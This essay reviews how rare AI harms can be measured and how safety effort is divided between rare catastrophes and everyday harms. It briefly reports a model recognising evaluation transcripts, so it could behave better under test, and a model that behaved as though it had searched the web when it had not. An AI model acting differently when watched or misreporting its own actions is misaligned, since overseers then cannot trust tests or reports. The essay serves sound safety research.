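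A test with no failures is much more informative about common failures than about rare ones. If the failure rate is 1% when risk is elevated and 0.5% when it isn't, 138 prompts without a failure are enough to halve the odds of elevated risk. All 520 without a failure would cut the odds by a factor of about 14, taking a 50% chance down to 7%.

In general, if the acceptable rate is $r$ times the elevated one, cutting the odds to a fraction $\tau$ of their starting value takes about

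$$n \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

prompts. With $r$ at one half, this gives:

| Effect on the odds of elevated risk | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one test result can shift the odds under a fixed budget. If the budget allows at most 100,000 prompts, even a perfect result can't halve the odds for a harm that occurs less often than about 1.4 times in 100,000.

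The boundary depends on debatable choices. Using a million prompts would lower it tenfold, and a large developer could probably afford that many. If the acceptable rate were close to zero instead of half the elevated rate, the boundary would fall to about 0.7 in 100,000. Neither change would help much with a harm that occurs once in a billion queries.

Severity enters the calculation through $\tau$. If releasing an unsafe model is $L$ times as bad as delaying a safe one, and $O_0$ is the prior odds of elevated risk, Kaur shows that a developer should require $\tau = 1/(L\,O_0)$. With even odds and a loss 100 times as bad as a delay, the last row of the table applies. Rarity is a much bigger obstacle to testing than severity, because the required number of prompts rises in proportion to a harm's rarity but only with the logarithm of $L$. A harm that is ten times as rare needs ten times as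 many prompts, while a loss a million times as bad as a delay needs only three times as many as one 100 times as bad.

Kaur also finds that, at the 0.1% rate, one failure in 520 prompts raises the odds of elevated risk by 54%, while a clean result lowers them by 23%. At the 1% rate, Kaur finds that the clean result is the stronger evidence, by a factor of 1.4, but both results favour the safer hypothesis. A model that fails 1% of the time would average about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure is fewer than expected. A reproducible failure also proves that the model can cause the harm, and no number of clean results can rule that out.

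### How eight test suites measure up

Kaur applied these formulas to eight well-known test suites. For a harm with a 1% rate, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight have that many. At 0.1%, a suite needs 2,995 prompts, and the largest has 2,100. A model with a 0.1% failure rate would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the largest suite would have to be about 143 times its current size.

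Comparing two models is harder still. If one model fails 1% of the time and another half as often, the suites have only a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. Kaur estimates that reaching an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

The audit is weak evidence about the suites' quality, because it uses only their size and assumes the harm rates. It also treats very different tests alike. The 250 prompts it counts for XSTest are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges both problems. These details don't affect the broad conclusion that the suites are large enough for common failures and far too small for very rare ones.

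Even a small test can put an upper limit on the failure rate. With no failures in 520 prompts, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.57%, or 1 in 174. Reporting that limit would require no further testing and would be much clearer than saying that the test found no harmful answers. A model within that limit could still fail more than 5,000 times in a million such requests.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the prompts are independent. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. If each template produces 25 prompts and the answers to them have a correlation of 0.1, those 25 give as much information as about seven independent prompts, and AdvBench's 520 give as much as about 153. A model with a 1% failure rate would then have about a 21% chance of passing all 520, instead of 0.5%.

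The problem is worse if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, because thousands of clean answers may then all result from the model recognising the test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The model could evidently have behaved differently in the tests, though this doesn't prove that it did.

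The formulas also depend on test prompts being representative of real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Part of this difference is deliberate, since the benchmarks imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmark prompts with.

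### Finding rare failures with fewer prompts

A test that separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply can provide more evidence without more prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a skilled team of testers gets a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails on a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts provide at the 0.1% rate. But if the team also gets a harmful answer from 85% of safe models, the ratio is only 0.67. Evaluators usually report how often an attack works on the model under test, but don't measure how often it works on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

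Williams and colleagues tried to make their test realistic by taking real ChatGPT conversations, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having a newer model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the newer model would misbehave after release. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, most forecasts were within two to five times the actual rate.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved a fault in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They did better than this assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half.

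The simulation still has to be large enough to include a failure. Williams and colleagues concede that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. It would have about a 10% chance of appearing.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. A model's answers vary, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt. The researchers estimated the probability of a dangerous answer for every query in a small test and looked at how quickly the highest probabilities grew as they added queries. The negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

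To see how the forecast works, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 9.21 and 6.91, so the forecast multiplies by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in queries. Doing this twice more gives 3.89 for the riskiest query in 100,000, which is a probability of about 2%.

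Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is impressive for a sample a hundredth of the size, but a forecast within that range can still be almost ten times too high or too low. Each forecast depends on the ten riskiest queries in the test, so a slightly different sample can change it. Most of the misuse experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer.

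The method assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. That assumption would fail if attackers adapted to the model or people started using it for something new. The researchers could check forecasts only up to hundreds of thousands of queries, while popular chatbots answer billions.

*Making rare answers more common.* Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost of measuring the probability for each query. They used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled answers from the copy, and corrected for the alteration. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the copy's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

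$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

If a copy of a model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer from the copy counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

The same study shows how much a single attempt can miss. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of StrongREJECT's requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request is weak evidence of how the model handles the subject.

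Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading models. The study covered only small open models and relied on an LLM judge to recognise harm. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, which can't confirm probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. One of their estimates is 5 in a trillion, which is too small for anyone to verify by ordinary sampling.

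Failures may also be concentrated in a few kinds of input. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found this when they varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. For one model and problem, about 82% of failures involved the fraction 2/7. Concentrating on the inputs most likely to cause errors, and correcting for that choice, cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. It also showed that models that were all more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4, which an ordinary test would miss.

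However, the search uses failures it has already found to choose where to look next. It has no guidance if the first round finds none, and Kim and colleagues excluded problems on which a model failed too rarely. This is a serious limitation for catastrophes, which may not occur in the first round. Nobody has shown that harmful answers cluster as neatly as arithmetic mistakes, either.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour without access to a model's internals. Its method, RareTrap, starts with a random set of prompts and keeps the 10% that produce the most extreme answers. It then generates similar prompts, keeps the most extreme 10% again, and repeats this until it reaches the behaviour of interest. Multiplying the shares kept in each round gives the estimated probability of that behaviour.

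For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the target was an answer of at least 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The method narrowed the prompts three times, and 23.3% of the final set reached the target. The estimate from 3,700 runs is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233, or about 1 in 4,300. Ordinary sampling with the same number of runs would probably have found one example or none.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones, but measured only overlong and repetitive answers. Length suits this method because a 2,000-token answer is measurably closer to the target than a 500-token one, which helps guide the search. A harm that either happens or doesn't would provide no such guidance. The estimates changed by up to a hundredfold when the researchers generated the starting prompts differently, and the researchers warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

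### What counts as severe

These methods could estimate how often a known failure happens with far fewer resources, but somebody still has to define the failure and decide how bad it is. Angell and colleagues count an answer as harmful if a judge scores it 0.75 or 1, and treat the two scores as equal. Eshra and colleagues use a severity scale, but it measures length or repetition, so 20,000 tokens of nonsense would rank above a short answer that leads to someone's death.

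Expert panels can help with harms too rare for any of these methods, although their estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary enormously. Even knowing exactly how often a failure occurs wouldn't settle whether to release a model. A model that answers a billion queries a day will produce a one-in-a-billion failure about once a day. A developer could reasonably accept that rate for rambling answers, but not for advice that kills the person who follows it.

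## Do importance rankings draw attention away from rare catastrophes?

Someone who worries about rare catastrophes could object to many of the rankings described so far. The objection goes like this:

1. Evaluators commonly measure importance with proxies that follow popularity or frequency.
2. Rare, severe harms score low on those proxies.
3. Developers, funders and regulators direct their effort towards whatever evaluations rank highly.
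4. So rare, severe harms get less effort than they warrant.

Even if a pageview ranking pulled effort away from pandemics, another ranking or a worried donor could restore it, so the conclusion follows only if nothing else replaces that effort. The word "warrant" also involves a moral judgement, because test results can't show how much effort a harm deserves.

### How rare, severe harms rank

Whether these harms rank low depends on the proxy.

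| Proxy | What moves a harm up | Where a rare, severe harm ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in real use | Frequency | Near the bottom |
| Wikipedia pageviews | Public curiosity | Low if obscure, high if famous |
| Incident reports | News coverage | Absent until it happens |
| Equal weight for every item | Number of items | Wherever the test's designers put it |
| Expert severity ratings | Expected damage | Near the top |

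The objection that importance rankings draw attention away from rare catastrophes applies best to rankings based on prevalence. It applies only partly to rankings based on pageviews, since famous dangers would pass AutoBencher's 500,000-view rule. Expert ratings draw attention toward rare catastrophes instead.

Safety tests also seem to use popularity proxies less often than the objection assumes. AutoBencher itself didn't use pageviews when it searched for harmful requests, and most safety benchmarks count every failure equally. Their scores reflect popularity or frequency only if the test items were chosen on that basis. WMDP's items, for example, were chosen to cover weapons and cyberattacks.

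Another version of the objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on the proxy. Most tests are too small to reveal very rare failures, so a developer who works only on the failures that tests reveal will neglect the rare ones, however heavily they are weighted.

### How developers and the EU choose risks

The companies with the most advanced models choose the risks in their safety frameworks mainly by severity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that create "new risks of severe harm". It tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. When OpenAI published this version, it said that a risk must be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable" to qualify. These criteria do not include how often the harm occurs.

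These criteria exclude most everyday failures, but they could also exclude some grave ones. One expert in the Delphi study feared a gradual loss of human judgement, which might be irremediable but would be very hard to measure. Requiring risks to be measurable could also exclude a catastrophe that nobody knows how to test for, even though the list is meant to cover the worst risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, defines catastrophic risks as those of "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI". It sets thresholds for four kinds of capability:

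- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- standing in for the few specialists who could develop new ones
- sabotage by misaligned AI systems in important roles
- automating research in fields such as AI and weapons development

For new weapons, Anthropic's policy focuses on events at least as bad as COVID-19. The company says it also considers non-catastrophic risks important, and it addresses those through its usage policy and its research on how AI affects society.

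The EU has a broader list. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers of the most powerful models a voluntary way to comply with part of the AI Act. It asks them to identify "systemic" risks by two routes. Four risks are always included:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
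- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Developers also have to list other possible risks and decide which are systemic. The examples they must consider include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health and harm to the environment.

The criteria for that decision are in an appendix, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online. A systemic risk must be "specific to high-impact capabilities", have "significant impact on the Union market", and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". Six other features strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic. Several favour catastrophes because they concern harm that spreads quickly, sets off other harms or is "difficult or impossible to reverse". But another is that the risk grows with the model's reach, so a common harm can qualify if it affects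 enough people. Under the code, developers also settle doubts about the appendix by considering both the probability and severity of harm.

A developer who follows the code can therefore decide, after analysis, that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, but can't leave nuclear weapons off the list. The objection is nearly backwards for these documents, which put severe harms first and include many common ones only as candidates or not at all.

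### Whether rankings change what people work on

The claim that effort follows rankings has the least evidence behind it. The best examples are cases where a model crossed a threshold and the company responded. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's framework, that level requires stronger safeguards.

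Those safeguards require a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. This shifts resources towards a severe risk, but the evaluation may not have caused all of the shift. As the article's title indicates, OpenAI was also responding to a security breach involving Hugging Face, and it would probably have tightened its monitoring after such a serious incident whatever its tests found.

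Anthropic says in its policy that earlier versions worked as a "forcing function", a commitment that made the company get things done. People inside the company are well placed to judge this, but they also have an interest in believing it. Testing the claim would require some idea of what Anthropic would have done without the policy.

Companies can also change what they must do in response to a test result. OpenAI had promised not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk, but it ended this promise in an April 2025 update that divided safety experts, Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. Its current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. A company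 can therefore keep ranking a severe risk as a top priority while requiring itself to do less about it.

A list of risks also doesn't show how many people are working on them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, but the framework's criteria would be the same whether or not the team existed.

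In most of these cases, the priorities also came before the evaluation, whereas the objection assumes that evaluations mostly shape priorities. OpenAI decided to track cybersecurity and then tested Astra for it. The drafters of the EU code named four risks and then asked developers to test their models for those risks. Test results didn't put these risks on the list, though they can affect how much work a company does on them.

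Regulators' lists seem to affect what companies write down. Manipulation is one of the four risks named in the EU's code but not one of the three areas in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how its practices fit EU and Californian law, covers manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. To find out whether the company now spends more on studying manipulation, a researcher could compare its work on manipulation before and after July 2025, when the final code appeared, with its work on a similar risk that the code doesn't name.

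None of this evidence concerns pageviews or prevalence. No study shows that AutoBencher's filter led any developer to work on economic history instead of poisoning, though it may have. It seems plausible that developers try to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks, since they advertise those scores. But a company can train a model to do better on a popular benchmark without taking anyone away from its biosecurity team.

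### Where safety research concentrates

Published papers give a rough picture of where effort goes. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. They credited each institution only for its share of a paper's authors.

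The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment, which means training models to behave as intended, and on testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in everyday use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched. Some of the counts were tiny:

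| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, addiction and similar | 16 | 6 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |

The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety. The study's other figures imply that these areas account for roughly a sixth of the safety papers, which is less alarming. The keyword search could also miss relevant work. Its medical terms are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper about giving patients the wrong dose might not match. Companies don't neglect everything on the list. The share of their papers that cover accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, is about twice the universities' share.

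The study shows how published work is distributed, but not why. Strauss and colleagues suggest two causes, commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology that emphasises unlikely catastrophes, but they don't test either. Commercial incentives could explain much of the pattern without any ideology, because alignment also makes products more useful and companies are reluctant to publish evidence that their chatbots are addictive. Universities may avoid studying such harms because they can't get the data. Companies may also do a lot of unpublished work on everyday harms.

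Much alignment research helps models follow ordinary instructions rather than prevent catastrophes. The study divides papers mainly by whether they deal with a model before or after release, so it can't show how much work goes to rare, severe harms.

*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review by Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. Most of the others were about engineering problems and cybersecurity, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a practical way to reduce some risk. Because the review covers only peer-reviewed work, it leaves out much of what AI companies publish, and the papers are now at least three years old. Still, it makes it hard to argue that fear of extinction dominated academic safety research by late 2023.

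Public benchmarks also lean towards familiar harms, since most of those that Yu and colleagues reviewed test only known risks. Developers' frameworks focus much more on catastrophe.

### Whether catastrophes crowd out everyday harms

Many critics of AI companies have the reverse worry, that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from people AI is harming now, as the journal *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, disputes its dismissal of existential risk. As the title suggests, even a low probability can justify taking a possible harm seriously if the harm is enormous.

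*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction argument, that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Such talk is supposed to do this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, moving companies' public statements towards future dangers, and leading politicians to legislate for AI systems that don't exist yet.

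Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of this. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and executives in other industries have also had great influence over policy, usually while playing down the risks of their products. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. They also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics and funding for it had held steady or grown.

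These are good reasons to doubt the strong version of the complaint. But attention to everyday harms could have grown even faster without the talk of extinction, so that talk may still have drawn some attention away from them. The laws mentioned are a few examples, not a systematic count. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. His affiliation is relevant, but it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

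Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. Someone worried about present harms might want to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about AI takeover might think this does nothing to prevent a takeover. A team with time for only one project would have to choose between cleaning the data and working on takeover risk.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws people's attention away from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. One group read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing.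 ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. The second and third experiments also asked how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If stories about extinction distract people, those who read them should give immediate harms lower ratings than the control group does. These are the differences:

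| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, here adjusted because the study tested many hypotheses.)

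Six of the seven differences go against the distraction theory, although only one of those is clearly more than noise. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact, fits the theory but narrowly missed the usual significance cut-off of 0.05. The drop didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The figures from that experiment imply a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 points is unlikely, at least among those participants.

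Reading headlines about extinction did make people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on the five-point scale. Participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. Reading five headlines once, as the participants did, is also very different from following years of news coverage.

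The bigger limitation is that worry isn't scarce in the way that money is. A person can become more afraid of extinction without becoming less afraid of fraud, but a foundation that gives $10 million to one cause can't give the same money to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction in its review of the debate. The experiments count against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi's method could help test this if the participants were officials or grant-makers dividing a fixed budget.

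Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to produce lasting public action, but that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, people who want more work on catastrophes have little to gain from dismissing everyday harms.

So there is no good evidence that attention to either kind of harm takes much effort away from the other. Both complaints could be true in different places. For example, a benchmark designer might neglect catastrophes while a company's policy team neglects bias. A survey of the public would not reveal either problem.

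### How much effort a harm warrants

Suppose researchers did find that rare catastrophes got 10% of all safety work. Whether that is too little depends on what makes effort worthwhile. One view is that effort should be proportional to expected harm, so a risk with twice the expected harm gets twice the work. The EU code roughly reflects this view, since it calls for developers to scrutinize systemic risks in proportion to those risks.

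But a large risk may be one that nobody knows how to reduce. For somebody with money to spend, it makes more sense to ask how much harm the next million dollars would prevent. In this invented example, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would do 5 million units of harm:

| | Common harm | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share prevented by the next $1 million | 1% | 0.1% |
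| Harm prevented | 10 | 5 |

The catastrophe has five times the expected harm, but money spent on preventing the common harm does twice as much good. If hardly anyone has worked on the catastrophe, though, the easy projects are still available, and the next million might prevent 0.5% of its expected harm instead of 0.1%. That would prevent 25 units of expected harm, which would make the catastrophe the better choice.

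Neglect matters here only because it makes progress easier. Many problems are neglected because they are unimportant or hopeless, so a small number of papers on a risk isn't enough to show that it deserves more attention.

The answer also depends heavily on the probability. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the same million prevents 2.5 units even in the neglected case, and spending it on the common harm again prevents more. The concerned experts and sceptical forecasters in the adversarial study described earlier differed by a factor of more than 160 on the chance of an existential catastrophe, far more than enough to change the result. Strauss and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether it exists. The comparison seems fair for a risk of one in a trillion, but not for one that many specialists put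 at several per cent.

Kasirzadeh recommends giving priority to safety problems that people can already measure and reduce, while keeping unlikely catastrophes in view. The reasons are that these problems are tractable and that visibly helping people now can build support for longer-term work. Some measures address both present harms and possible catastrophes. For example, the near-miss reporting system that Kasirzadeh also proposes could reveal a fault that has hurt a few people before it hurts a great many.

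This arithmetic doesn't easily account for a duty to the people whom AI is harming now. Strauss and colleagues mention lawsuits alleging that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. If the allegations are true, the company owes those teenagers something, even if spending the money elsewhere would prevent more expected harm. A developer also has a duty to future victims, and its duty not to cause a pandemic is at least as strong as its duty not to hurt current users. But fulfilling one duty doesn't excuse it from the other, just as a chemical company can't stop treating its waste water because it has spent so much on preventing explosions.

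This duty falls mainly on whoever causes the harm and on the regulators meant to protect the victims. A charitable foundation that built neither the chatbot nor the model that could help make a weapon is freer to spend its money where it prevents the most harm. The same distribution of work could therefore be right for a foundation and wrong for a developer.
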